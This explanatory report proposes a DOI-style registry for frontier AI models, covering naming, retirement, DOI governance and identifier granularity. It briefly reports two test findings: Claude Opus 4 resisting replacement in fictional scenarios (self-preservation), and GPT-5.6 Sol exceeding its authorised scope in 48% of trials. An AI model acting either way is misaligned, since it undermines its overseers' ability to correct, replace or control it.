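# The DOI system as a template for a registry of frontier AI models and their safety documents

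## How AI models are named today, and what a DOI is

The digital object identifier (DOI) system gives journal articles, datasets, films and other things permanent names that lead to current information about them. Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have no comparable system. Each developer names its models by its own conventions, and some names change meaning or stop working within months of release. A registry based on the DOI system would give every frontier model a stable name that leads to the documents about its safety. Whether that system is a suitable template depends on what a model is, how developers name models now, and what a DOI guarantees.

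### Models, weights and system cards

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture, which sets the form of the calculation, and its weights, typically billions of numbers learned in training, together determine how it responds. Training keeps changing the weights, so developers save exact copies along the way, called checkpoints. If a developer releases one checkpoint, trains it further and releases the result, the second release is a different checkpoint, even if the name stays the same.

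Frontier models are the most capable AI models, but the category has no precise boundary. Laws often approximate capability by the amount of computation used in training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers send requests to the models. These customers use a deployed service, which combines the model with the developer's instructions, safety filters, tools and routing software. The developer can change the service without changing the weights.

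With a major release, developers usually publish a system card (some call it a model card), which describes the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) recounts an example from the Claude 4 card, in which testers put Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where it was about to be taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, and when the scenario left it no other option, it turned to "concerning misaligned behaviors". Such a finding applies to the checkpoint the testers ran and may not hold for the next one, so a reader of the card needs to know which model it describes.

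### Product names, aliases and snapshots

Some names for AI models are tied more firmly than others to a particular checkpoint. The public sees a product name, such as GPT-5.5 Instant. Programmers use models through an API, an interface for software, and include a model ID in each request. An ID can be a snapshot, which the developer promises to keep pointing to the same model, or an alias, which the developer can move from one snapshot to another.

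Product names identify models least precisely. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, to make its answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as an update, and the name did not change. Two people who quoted "GPT-5.5 Instant" a week apart could have been quoting models that behaved differently.

Developers deliberately repoint aliases to different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company repointed `chat-latest` in August, October and November 2026, each time describing the target only as the latest model available in ChatGPT. Readers of a study that cites `chat-latest` therefore cannot identify the checkpoint from the alias alone. Google keeps better records. Its notes show that `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An alias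 can also have the name of a model family but point to only one of its members. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, but a request to `gpt-5.6` goes to Sol.

Snapshots are supposed to solve this. For some years their IDs included a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07` or `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, but that convention is fading. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation onward, the company's IDs have no date but are still fixed. This can mislead outsiders, because `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which has the same form, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for its flagship model of September 2026, recommends using snapshots to lock in one version, but the only snapshot it lists is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Nobody can tell from that ID alone whether it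 would still refer to the same version if OpenAI revised the model.

A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the name will keep pointing to the same model either. In April 2025 Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. It redirected that name to a newer version on 6 May and to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro on 26 June, so the name had pointed to three models in twelve weeks. Customers should expect some changes to previews, but even for its stable names Google commits only to models that "usually don't change".

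Anthropic makes the firmest commitment of the three companies. It does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and it releases improved versions under new IDs. But it warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change while the weights stay fixed, and that customers may occasionally notice minor differences. OpenAI made a larger change in September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, when it fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix may have left the weights unchanged. The models' names stayed the same, so test results from before and after the fix carry the same label.

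The opposite problem, several names for one model, is milder but also common. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic documents a third format for Amazon's. Someone who collects incident reports from all three platforms has to know that these names refer to the same weights.

### What happens to a name at retirement

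Developers retire models regularly, mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out a life cycle with four stages: active, legacy (no further updates), deprecated (still working, with a retirement date and a recommended replacement) and retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists notice periods of at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. After a model is retired, requests that use its name fail at both companies, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to use the model for longer.

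On its Gemini API, Google often keeps an old model name working but sends the requests to a newer model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's own announcements, lists the most recent cases.

| Model ID | Date of change | What a request gets afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-4-20250514` | 15 June 2026 | An error | Anthropic |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | No access | OpenAI |
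| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | 9 March 2026 | An answer from `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | Google |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | 8 October 2026 | An answer from `gemini-3.6-flash` | Google |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | 1 December 2026 | An answer from `gemini-3.8-flash` | Releasebot |

Redirection keeps a business's software from breaking, but it is worse than an error for anyone who wants to know which model produced a result. An evaluator who reran an old safety test on `gemini-3.5-flash` in November would have got results from Gemini 3.6 Flash without changing any code, even though Google gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name. The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash moves users to a different product line, with different prices and some incompatible settings. On its cloud platform, however, Google typically returns an error for a retired ID.

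Models are also replaced quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026, and from 15 December, nine weeks later, requests for Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can still exist after it is retired. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights of Claude Opus 4, the model from the shutdown scenarios, are in storage, and the findings in its system card are still of interest. But the ID that programmers and researchers used for it on Anthropic's API now returns "not found". Anthropic's partners set their own retirement dates, so the same model can be retired in one place and available in another.

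### Persistent identifiers and how a DOI works

A persistent identifier is a name that an organisation commits to keeping unique and working over time. An ordinary web address does not qualify, because pages move and sites close. Persistence depends more on that commitment, and on the people who maintain the identifier's records, than on any property of the string.

The DOI is a persistent identifier in this sense. It has been in use since 1998, and ISO's *Information and documentation* (2025), the third edition of the standard ISO 26324, defines its form and how it works. The "digital" in the name describes the identifier, and the object it identifies can be physical, digital or abstract. The standard would therefore allow a DOI for a model whose weights sit on a private server and can't be downloaded.

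The DOI 10.1515/libri-2020-0018 identifies Jia Liu's overview of the DOI system, published in the journal *Libri* in 2021. The part before the slash is the prefix. The 10 marks the string as a DOI, and 1515 identifies the registrant, the organisation that registers the DOI and maintains its record (here, the journal's publisher). The part after the slash is the suffix, which the registrant chooses. The whole string must be unique, and the standard treats it as opaque, which means that users should not read anything into it. In this example, the suffix contains the journal's title and the year 2020, which could mislead users because the article belongs to the 2021 volume. DataCite's *DOI Persistence*, a help page from one of the agencies that register DOIs, advises registrants to avoid meaningful suffixes because nobody can edit the DOI if the meaning changes.

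Each DOI has a record that holds a web address for the article and metadata, which is structured information such as the author, title, journal and page numbers. Looking up the address from the DOI is called resolution. When a reader clicks on 10.1515/libri-2020-0018, the request goes to the Handle System, a lookup service that the DONA Foundation maintains. The service finds the entry for that DOI and returns the current address, which the reader's browser opens. If the publisher rebuilds its website, it enters the new address in the record once, and every citation already in print continues to work.

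Only the DOI name itself is permanent. Once a DOI is public, DataCite does not allow anyone to delete it or change its characters, but the object's address, metadata and availability can all change. If an author retracts a dataset, or a repository registers something by mistake, the repository can remove the DOI from search results and point it to a tombstone page, a notice left where the object used to be. The DOI still resolves, so a user can expect to find information about the object, though not necessarily the object itself. The user can infer nothing about the object's quality from the DOI. Registrants also have to keep the address up to date, or the DOI will eventually lead to a dead page.

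Neither way of retiring a model name meets this standard. A DOI for Claude Opus 4 would lead to a notice of its retirement instead of an error. A DOI for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not be reassigned to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the ISO standard permanently assigns each DOI name to its object. Google could still send its customers' requests to another model, but citations of the DOI would still refer to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

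### The proposal

The proposal is to copy this arrangement for frontier AI models. A central foundation would set the rules and appoint registration agencies, as the DOI Foundation does. Developers would register each model with an agency and receive an identifier for it that nobody could delete or reassign. The identifier would lead to a public record of the model's developer, release date, current status and relations to earlier and later models, with links to its system card and any other safety documents. The record would stay up after the developer retired the model and would show the retirement date. Researchers, regulators and courts could then cite the identifier where they now cite a product name. No such registry is known to operate.

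Parts of the idea have been published. In *Algorithmic Identity Based on Metaparameters*, Braga, Braga and colleagues (2026) propose DOIs for abstract algorithms, particular pieces of code and trained models. A trained model's DOI would cover both its weights file and its model card. The metadata would name a legally responsible institution, and they offer a rule for when a changed model needs a new DOI. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial, and they caution that a DOI would establish a model's identity but not that it behaves well.

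A DOI-style registry might fail for AI models partly because they can change after release. A published article mostly stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model, adjust its filters or reroute its traffic at any time. Requiring a new identifier for every change would create too many records for anyone to consult, while never requiring one would make the identifier as imprecise as a product name. Anthropic already freezes the weights behind each model ID, so a registry would at least have something fixed to name. Most changes are to the aliases and the service around the model.

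The other is that only a handful of companies build frontier models. DOI agencies serve large communities of publishers, universities and archives, in which no single registrant matters much. An agency for frontier developers might have fewer than ten members, depend on them for its income, and have to ask them for documents they would rather not publish.

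## How the DOI Foundation, its agencies and registrants divide the work

A DOI keeps working because several organisations have signed contracts to maintain it. ISO, the international standards body, appoints the DOI Foundation to run the system. The foundation appoints registration agencies, and the agencies sign up registrants, who own or publish the objects being identified. Each level has its own duties, but no one above the registrants has to check that what they register is true.

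### From ISO to the registrant

ISO publishes the DOI standard, ISO 26324, but does not run the system. The standard requires a registration authority to administer the identifiers, and the DOI Foundation holds that position under an agreement with ISO. According to the DOI Foundation's *About Us*, this arrangement legally binds the foundation to maintain the system and means that another organisation can take over if the foundation cannot continue.

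The foundation is a small US non-profit, registered in Delaware in 1997, that contracts out its technical, legal and financial work. ProPublica's *International Doi Foundation Inc*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, shows no spending on salaries in 2023. The Corporation for National Research Initiatives (CNRI), which developed the Handle System, built and maintains the servers that resolve DOIs.

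The DOI Foundation's *Process of Becoming a Registration Agency* sets out three steps. An organisation joins the foundation as a general member, applies to the board, and signs an agreement if the board accepts it. General membership costs $35,000 a year, though the board can reduce this to as little as $11,500. The board has full discretion over applications and is unlikely to accept an applicant that offers only registration. It looks for services that use the identifiers, such as links from an article's references to the articles they cite. An agency that sells a useful service has a steady income, which also pays to keep the identifiers working.

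*Registration Agencies* (2016), a chapter of the DOI Foundation's handbook, describes an agency's daily work. The agency gives each registrant a prefix and has the operator of the Handle System add it to the directory. It stores a minimum set of metadata for each DOI and checks that the metadata is consistent and in the right format. It must also make sure that only the registrant, or someone with the registrant's permission, can change the record.

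A registrant can pay its agency to keep the record current, but the registrant remains responsible for it. The DOI Foundation's *Who are the members & users?* explains that registrants do not have to join the foundation. They are customers of an agency, and a registrant with several kinds of material can use several agencies. Anyone can look up a DOI for free.

### What an appointment certifies

Under the DOI Foundation's *Registration Agency Agreement* (2016), an agency's main duties are to run enough infrastructure to provide the basic services, offer them at cost and on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms, follow the foundation's policies and pay its fees. Law Insider's *Registration Agency Agreement* (2023) recorded a newer template in February 2023, so some clauses may have changed. The main duties probably have not, because the summary in the foundation's newer handbook, *RA Agreement*,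 lists the same ones.

An agency makes only a limited promise about quality. It must adopt "reasonable procedures" to meet the system's standards, subject to its "need to rely on information obtained from Registrants". It can therefore reject a record that has no title or a malformed date, but it does not have to check whether the title and date are correct.

By appointing an agency, the DOI Foundation certifies that the agency will provide a reliable service and that someone will look after its DOIs if it closes, but not that its records are true. If an agency for AI models worked on the same terms, a developer could register a system card that misreported the model's tests without the agency breaking any of its commitments.

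Registrants and readers generally cannot enforce the agreement between the foundation and an agency, because they are not parties to it. The agreement caps most liability between the two parties at the fees the agency paid in the previous twelve months. The foundation's main sanction is to end the agency's appointment. It can do so if the agency fails to correct a serious breach within 90 days of written notice, or to pay an overdue bill within 30.

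### Who governs the foundation

The agencies govern the DOI Foundation, which appoints them. The foundation's *Board & Governance* lists twelve directors, one from each agency, and the foundation pays none of them. General members can also vote, but none currently has a seat on the board.

A change to the technical specification, the policies or the fees goes first to a working group of all the agencies, which decides by majority unless its members have agreed otherwise. The board must then approve the change, and it binds every agency six months later. If the change makes an agency's work materially more expensive, the agency has 30 days to give notice and can leave five months after that, at about the time the change takes effect.

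This arrangement gives control to the organisations that would suffer most if DOIs stopped working, and each agency has one director, whatever its size. But the board has no seats for readers or for registrants as such, and its members decide whether to admit organisations that might compete with them.

A rule against exclusive territories limits that conflict of interest. The DOI Foundation does not normally give any agency sole rights over a country or a broad field such as audio. It reasons that digital material falls into too many overlapping categories for firm borders. When an applicant's market overlaps with an existing agency's, the foundation tells both and asks them to find a solution that helps the whole system grow. China, for example, has two agencies, Chinese DOI and CNKI, which both handle journals and dissertations.

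The foundation can make an exception for an agency that serves only a closed community. In 2016 it had made only one, for the Publications Office of the European Union, which registers official EU documents. Even then, the DOI Foundation's agreement only stops other agencies from soliciting customers in the exclusive field. They may still accept a customer who comes to them. The foundation also promises not to create an exclusive field where an agency already works.

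### When an agency or the foundation fails

All agencies agree to take on the responsibilities of any agency that stops operating, according to the DOI Foundation's *What are Registration Agencies?*. The Foundation's *IDF RA suspension and termination procedures* (2005) sets out how this works.

The foundation can first suspend an agency that breaks the rules. A suspended agency gets no new prefixes, but it can still edit its existing DOIs and create new ones under the prefixes it has. If the foundation then terminates the appointment, the agency loses the ability to edit anything, and its DOIs go one of three ways:

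- Another agency takes them over under an agreement with the old one.
- They stay in the foundation's directory, and another agency manages them.
- The foundation manages them itself and points them to a fixed message, for example that the agency which assigned the DOI is no longer active.

Under the last option, the DOI still resolves, but a reader who clicks on it gets a notice about the agency instead of the article. The procedure also requires the former agency to pay for the upkeep of any DOIs it doesn't transfer, which a bankrupt agency could not do. The other agencies or the foundation would then presumably have to cover the cost.

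A successor also receives only limited data. Under the DOI Foundation's *Policy on use of data in the DOI System*, a failed agency's DOI names, their directory entries and their kernel metadata (the small set of descriptive fields common to the whole system) pass to the foundation or to another agency. Each agency sets its own policy for other metadata. In a registry of AI models, the links to safety documents might be among these extra fields, so the registry's founders would have to require the transfer of those links in the contract.

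The 2005 procedure makes one exception to the permanence of DOIs. If a departing agency acts in bad faith, for instance by creating a mass of DOIs that nobody can pay for, the foundation can delete them with the board's approval.

The DOI Foundation's agreement also covers its own collapse. If the foundation dissolves without an adequate successor, or loses its licence to use the Handle System, any agency can start a restructuring. The agencies keep their rights, meet to choose one or more successors, and can have the foundation's rights in the system and its trademarks transferred at fair market value once its creditors have been satisfied. If the foundation has only defaulted on its Handle licence, the agencies can remedy the default themselves. These clauses matter because an outside supplier provides the technology that makes every DOI work.

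### How the agencies share the costs

The foundation recovers its costs from the agencies and other members. The DOI Foundation's 2016 handbook calculated a single yearly fee, the same for each agency apart from some exceptions, with this formula:

F = A + B + C + D − E

H = F ÷ G

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The foundation's central costs, excluding B and C |
| B | Operating costs that the foundation pays under its technical services agreement |
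| C | Fees that the foundation pays for the Handle System |
| D | Any adjustment, up or down, to keep an agreed cash reserve |
| E | Income from sources other than agencies, such as general members' fees |
| F | The sum that the agencies must cover together |
| G | The number of agencies in that year |
| H | The fee for each agency |

An agency's fee does not depend on how many DOIs it registers. In 2016 a new agency paid $35,000 in its first year and $75,000 in each later year.

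It is unclear whether the foundation still uses this formula. *Fee Structure for Registration Agencies*, in the DOI Foundation's newer handbook, keeps the principle of cost recovery but omits the formula. The foundation's *Sustainability* gives an annual budget of around $1 million, about 70% of it for infrastructure, and says that the board sets and reviews the fees every year.

The old formula still gives a plausible agency fee with current figures. The foundation's one general member and two affiliate members would bring in $39,000 at full rates. If costs A, B and C total $1 million and the reserve needs no adjustment, the twelve agencies would have to cover the remaining $961,000, or about $80,000 each, which is close to the 2016 fee. This suggests that the formula could still cover the foundation's costs without a much higher fee, but the board could have reached a similar total by charging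 agencies different amounts.

The foundation owed $568,000 more than it owned at the end of 2011, according to filings that ProPublica collected. It has run a surplus every year since, and by the end of 2023 its net assets were $1.08 million, slightly more than it spent that year. It has also repaid the loans that the founding organisations made to support the system.

Each agency decides how to charge its registrants. DataCite (2026) announced in April that it would stop charging by the number of DOIs and ask members to fund the shared infrastructure collectively. Crossref, the agency for most scholarly publishers, still earns about 60% of its revenue from registration fees, according to its *Fee update*. But it will reduce most of these fees in January 2027 and abolish those for older material.

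Fixed costs are hard for a small agency to cover. In its *Business Model for Registration Agencies*, the DOI Foundation expects an agency to register many thousands or millions of DOIs, and warns that smaller agencies will probably not be viable alone, though they could share back-office services. A register of frontier AI models would be far below that size.

### Twelve agencies, one of them dominant

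The DOI Foundation counted 3,071,362,438 resolutions in December 2025, or about 1,150 a second. It was the first month above three billion. Self-identified machines made 19% of the requests, and the foundation believes the true share is higher.

The DOI Foundation's *Existing Registration Agencies* credits Crossref with about 180 million records and more than 90% of all DOI usage. The page lists over 24,000 Crossref members in 166 countries, and Crossref put the number at 25,000 in August 2026. Seven of the twelve agencies, including Crossref and DataCite, mainly serve researchers and their publishers. Others include EIDR, which identifies films and television programmes, and HAND, which identifies performers, athletes and fictional characters.

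This concentration weakens two of the system's apparent strengths. The agencies' promise to take over from one another is credible if a small agency fails, but if Crossref failed, the others would have to absorb many times their own workload. And the system's success since 1998 has mostly been in academic publishing, where authors already cited one another's work and publishers wanted those citations to link, so it is weaker evidence that a DOI agency can succeed in an industry without such a habit.

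### Fake DOIs

Only appointed agencies can issue real DOIs, but anyone can type a string that looks like one. In January 2026, the DOI Foundation's *WARNING* (2026) listed eight websites that imitate the foundation's logo or system and purport to register identifiers.

Jonathan Clark, the foundation's managing agent, described the problem of fake DOIs in EIDR's *'Dodgy,' 'Fake,' 'Made Up'* (2025). Some don't resolve. Predatory journals, which charge authors a fee for publication without proper review, use fake DOIs to look respectable, and a deceived author can lose as much as $1,000. Other sites sell DOI-like strings to small publishers that think they can't afford an agency's fees. Clark also said that purveyors of "dodgy science", such as flat-earthers, attach fake DOIs to their work to make it look credible.

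A reader can expose most fake DOIs by entering them on the foundation's website. This works even when the forger has copied a genuine prefix and invented the suffix, because the directory has no entry for the whole name. Clicking on the link instead is unreliable, since some forgers make it lead to their own page.

The foundation has weaker tools against the sellers. Clark sends them a cease-and-desist notice and reports the trademark or copyright infringement to the company that hosts the site. The host usually takes the site down, but it always comes back after a while. The foundation's list in January still included all seven schemes that EIDR listed in September 2025, along with an eighth, the website of a journal of geocentric cosmology.

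Fakes can also spread through databases that readers trust. *Concerns regarding stealth journal transfers and DOI mismanagement*, a post on Crossref's community forum, describes journals that began to print unregistered DOI-like strings after a change of owner. Web of Science and Scopus, two major indexes of research, had copied the strings into their records. The central directory had worked correctly, but people can use it to detect a fake only if they look the string up. Regulators and journalists using a registry of AI models would likewise need to look identifiers up instead of accepting them on sight.

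### BSI Identify

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the DOI agency closest in purpose to a safety registry. It runs BSI Identify, which gives construction products DOIs called Universal Persistent Identification Numbers (UPINs).

In October 2015, before the disaster that made the idea urgent, BSI began a two-year research project with RIBA Enterprises, a company that supplied information to architects and builders, and the Construction Products Association, a trade body. Construction Management's *Innovate UK funds research into 'ISBN numbers' for building components* put the budget at £1.2 million, of which a government agency paid £592,000. The partners found that the industry already had many identifiers. Most were used by only one firm or system, and a single product could acquire several as it moved through the supply chain.

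According to BSI's *A 5 Year Reflection on Access to Construction Product Information*, the DOI was attractive because it could outlast both the manufacturer and BSI. This matters because a building may stand longer than either.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. According to BSI's *Accountability in every brick*, many residents of other tower blocks then wanted to know whether their buildings had the same cladding, and for many buildings nobody could readily tell them. Judith Hackitt's official 2018 review called for better labelling and traceability of products and cited BSI's research. BSI launched the service in November 2021.

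A manufacturer registers a product, receives a UPIN and can print it on the product as a QR code. Anyone who scans the code reaches a page with the product's specification, installation instructions, certificates and any safety or recall notice. The manufacturer pays a yearly subscription that depends on its turnover. BSI's *Our Service For Manufacturers* describes BSI as the only agency authorised to issue identifiers for construction products. BSI may have been granted exclusivity in this field after 2016, or it may have no competitor.

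There is little evidence about the uptake of BSI Identify. BSI's five-year review does not say how many manufacturers or products use it, only that the service already holds documents such as installation guidance and safety evidence for "several products". The UK housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) still found limited traceability from manufacture to installation more than four years after the service launched. In GS1 UK's *Construction's product information problem*, a survey of more than 300 construction professionals, 48% called the industry's management of product information highly disorganised. GS1 has an interest in that result because it promotes a rival identifier, the number behind retail barcodes, but the ministry reached a similar view. Neither source measured BSI Identify itself, but they show that a voluntary registry had not solved the industry's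 problem.

New laws may increase demand. The ministry plans to introduce digital identifiers and product records, and a 2024 EU regulation requires persistent identification codes for the digital "passports" of construction products. But manufacturers could meet the EU rule without BSI, because the standards being prepared also recognise GS1's numbers.

The service also does not check whether the information it links to is accurate, just as the DOI system does not. The manufacturer controls everything on its product's page. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry had revealed dishonest and misleading marketing by manufacturers, and a permanent link to a misleading data sheet would not have protected anyone. To address this problem, the MHCLG white paper separately proposes letting the national regulator demand relevant test results.

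BSI Identify handles changes to a product mostly by adding information to its page, which can hold current and past documents, show whether the product is still available, and point to a replacement. BSI's instructions for manufacturers contain no rule for when an altered product needs a new UPIN. If a manufacturer changed the core of an insulation panel but kept the old UPIN, someone who scanned a panel fitted ten years earlier would reach a page whose latest fire certificate describes a different core. The older certificate might still be there, but they could not tell from the UPIN alone which one applies to their panel.

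## What an identifier would name: family, checkpoint or deployed service

People use "the model" for at least five different things, so what an AI model's identifier refers to would be unclear from the start, whereas with a construction product the doubt begins when the manufacturer alters it. A registry would have to decide which of these things get identifiers before it could attach a system card to any of them.

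### Five things that people call "the model"

| Object | Example | Question that its identifier would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | GPT-6.2 | Which group of models does this document concern? |
| Checkpoint | The weights behind `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Which weights did the testers run? |
| Compressed or fine-tuned copy | A compressed copy of Qwen2.5-7B | Which altered weights did someone run? |
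| Deployed service | GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on a given day | What did the customer use? |
| Agent | Devin, a coding agent | What took the actions that led to an incident? |

A family name helps people find documents, but it doesn't identify which model was tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two models under one number, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, so a result for "GPT-6.2" could belong to either. The boundaries of a family also depend on how it is defined. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, descend from one another. It puts Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, which share a name and differ in size, in different families because each is a separate starting point for later models.

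A checkpoint identifier is the natural match for a system card because testers run particular weights, but many people use altered copies of those weights. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, often on examples of a single task. Both produce new weights, and a compressed copy can behave differently even when its overall score barely changes.

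*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly. Singh also compressed Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with two standard methods and gave the copies 1,000 school mathematics problems. Copies made by the two methods averaged 74.28% and 73.70% but disagreed on almost 18% of the problems.

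Each method adjusts the compression with a sample of text, and Singh repeated the experiment with five samples. In five of eight comparisons, covering four models and two tests, changing the sample changed which method performed better. "The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B" therefore refers to more than one object, and a similar overall score does not justify a developer's assumption that the original's system card applies to a compressed copy. The tests measured mathematics and general knowledge, so they do not show that compression weakens a model's safety training.

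A deployed service adds further layers to a checkpoint, such as safeguards. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The figure for Sol describes a model without protections that customers would normally have had, so it belongs in the record of a checkpoint and would be misleading in the record of a service.

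An agent combines a model with instructions, tools and often a memory, and its operator may be a different company from the model's developer. Devin's makers said in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that they were integrating the model into their product on launch day. An agent can therefore change models without changing its name.

### The standard's test: a functional need to distinguish

ISO 26324 allows a separate DOI for any object that someone has a functional need to distinguish from others. A publisher can give separate DOIs to a novel, one edition of it and a single chapter, or register only the novel. The standard does not specify whether a model family, a checkpoint or a deployed service should have a DOI.

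The DOI standard lets each community choose the level of detail because the right level depends on how people use the identifiers. Researchers usually cite whole articles, so most journals do not register paragraphs. A film distributor has to tell the cinema version from the director's cut, or it may deliver the wrong one. A single rule for both would give journals too many identifiers or film distributors too few.

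For frontier models, which things need identifiers depends on what people will use the registry to find out: what the developer tested, what caused an incident, and what a customer used. A developer saves many checkpoints during training, and most never leave the company, so nobody outside has a reason to cite them. But if the system card reports tests on an early checkpoint, that checkpoint should have an identifier, even though no customer used it, so that readers know the tested weights differ from the released ones.

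Braga and colleagues propose a DOI for each trained model, which would correspond to a checkpoint. They also propose DOIs for abstract algorithms and code, but these would reveal little about a language model's safety, because most of its behaviour comes from the learned weights. Their proposed DOI for every API comes closer to identifying a deployed service. But one API can offer dozens of models, so its DOI alone could not show which model a customer used.

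### Version and concept identifiers

Research repositories already use two levels of DOI for datasets and software that change. A version identifier names one fixed state of an object, and a concept identifier names the object across all its versions. Singh's own data and software are an example. They are on Zenodo, a repository that the physics laboratory CERN runs, under these DOIs:

| DOI | What it identifies |
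|---|---|
| 10.5281/zenodo.21708922 | The collection across all versions (concept) |
| 10.5281/zenodo.21708923 | Version 1.0.0, now superseded |
| 10.5281/zenodo.21939143 | Version 1.2.0, which the paper describes |

The paper cites the last of these, so a reader who follows the link will reach version 1.2.0 even if Singh has published a newer one. Version 1.0.0 contains findings that Singh later revised, and Singh left it online so that readers could see the correction. A developer that corrected a system card could also keep the earlier version online.

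CERN's *DOI versioning* explains the rules for repositories of this kind. The repository registers a concept DOI and a version DOI when someone first publishes a record, and another version DOI each time they publish new files. A change to the title or description does not need a new version DOI. Authors should normally cite the version DOI, and use the concept DOI only when they mean the evolving work.

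CERN keeps version numbers out of its DOIs and warns that adding ".v2" to one will not lead to a second version. The repository uses machine-readable metadata to record that two DOIs identify versions of the same work.

A registry of AI models could adopt most of this, but not the rule that a concept DOI leads to the latest version. A concept identifier for a model should lead to a page that lists every registered member of the family and shows how they are related, which the DOI system permits because the registrant chooses the address. If it led to the latest version, as aliases such as `chat-latest` do, someone who followed a 2026 citation of the family in 2028 would arrive at the system card of a model that did not exist when the author wrote. "Latest" is also ambiguous when versions branch. If a developer released a new checkpoint in July and a compressed copy of the previous one in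 August, the August release would be the latest.

Modified copies made by outsiders are harder to classify. By mid-2025, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 known descendants on Hugging Face, according to Laufer and colleagues. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Developers then altered some of those copies, for five generations in all. If each descendant counted as a version of Granite, IBM's version history would consist mostly of models that IBM had neither made nor tested.

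Dataset publishers offer a better precedent. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a dataset of plant and animal traits that extends an earlier dataset of species. Its creators gave the extension its own concept DOI instead of publishing it as a new version of the original, so each dataset has an independent history. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model could likewise register a new concept identifier and link it to the parent checkpoint, so the original developer's identifiers would cover only its own releases.

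### DOIs on Hugging Face

Some AI models already have DOIs. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains that owners of models and datasets can get one by pressing a button in the settings and agreeing to send their name to DataCite, which registers the DOI. The DOI applies to the current revision, the exact state of the files at that moment. If the owner changes the model, they can press the button again for a new DOI, and the old one becomes outdated. Zenodo, by contrast, registers a new DOI automatically with every new version. Hugging Face's instructions do not mention a concept DOI covering all revisions.

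Once a model has a DOI, its owner cannot delete it, rename it or change who can see it without asking Hugging Face's support staff. One user, nioni, created a DOI by accident, wrote to support twice without an answer, and could remove the model only after contacting staff through a chat channel (*Delete a repository with DOI*).

This lock is stricter than the DOI system's rules, which allow a tombstone page to replace a withdrawn object. The difference would matter for frontier models because a developer that discovered a dangerous capability in an open-weight model should be able to withdraw the files at once, while the registry kept the record and the system card.

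Few owners use the service. Laufer and colleagues found that "only a small subset" of models had DOIs. A list on Hugging Face, apparently from July 2025, contains at least 2,300 such models. The highest DOI number in a sample of 300 entries is 5976, so if Hugging Face numbers its DOIs in sequence, it had issued about 6,000 by then, some of them for datasets and older revisions. That would mean between 0.12% and 0.32% of the 1.86 million models had a DOI.

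Few frontier developers use Hugging Face's DOI service. None of those 300 entries, which include the first 100 on the list, comes from the official accounts of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral. The most prominent exceptions are Kimi-K2-Instruct, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Command R+, from the Canadian developer Cohere. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, has a DOI through a community account. The sample also includes two models that the company TNG derived from DeepSeek's, but none of DeepSeek's own. Many other entries are small personal projects, and two are named "test". Developers cannot use the service for closed models, because those models have no files on the site.

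Models with DOIs get 29 times as many downloads as models without, but this is weak evidence that DOIs attract users. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a DOI may make a model more visible and trustworthy, or that people may choose models that are already popular and well documented. Owners of popular models may also be more likely to register DOIs for them.

Links between parents and copies are more common than DOIs, though still incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a tag naming the model they came from. Some untagged models are originals with no parent to name, so the share of copies with a tag must be higher, but the tags alone don't show how much higher.

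### One model, two scores

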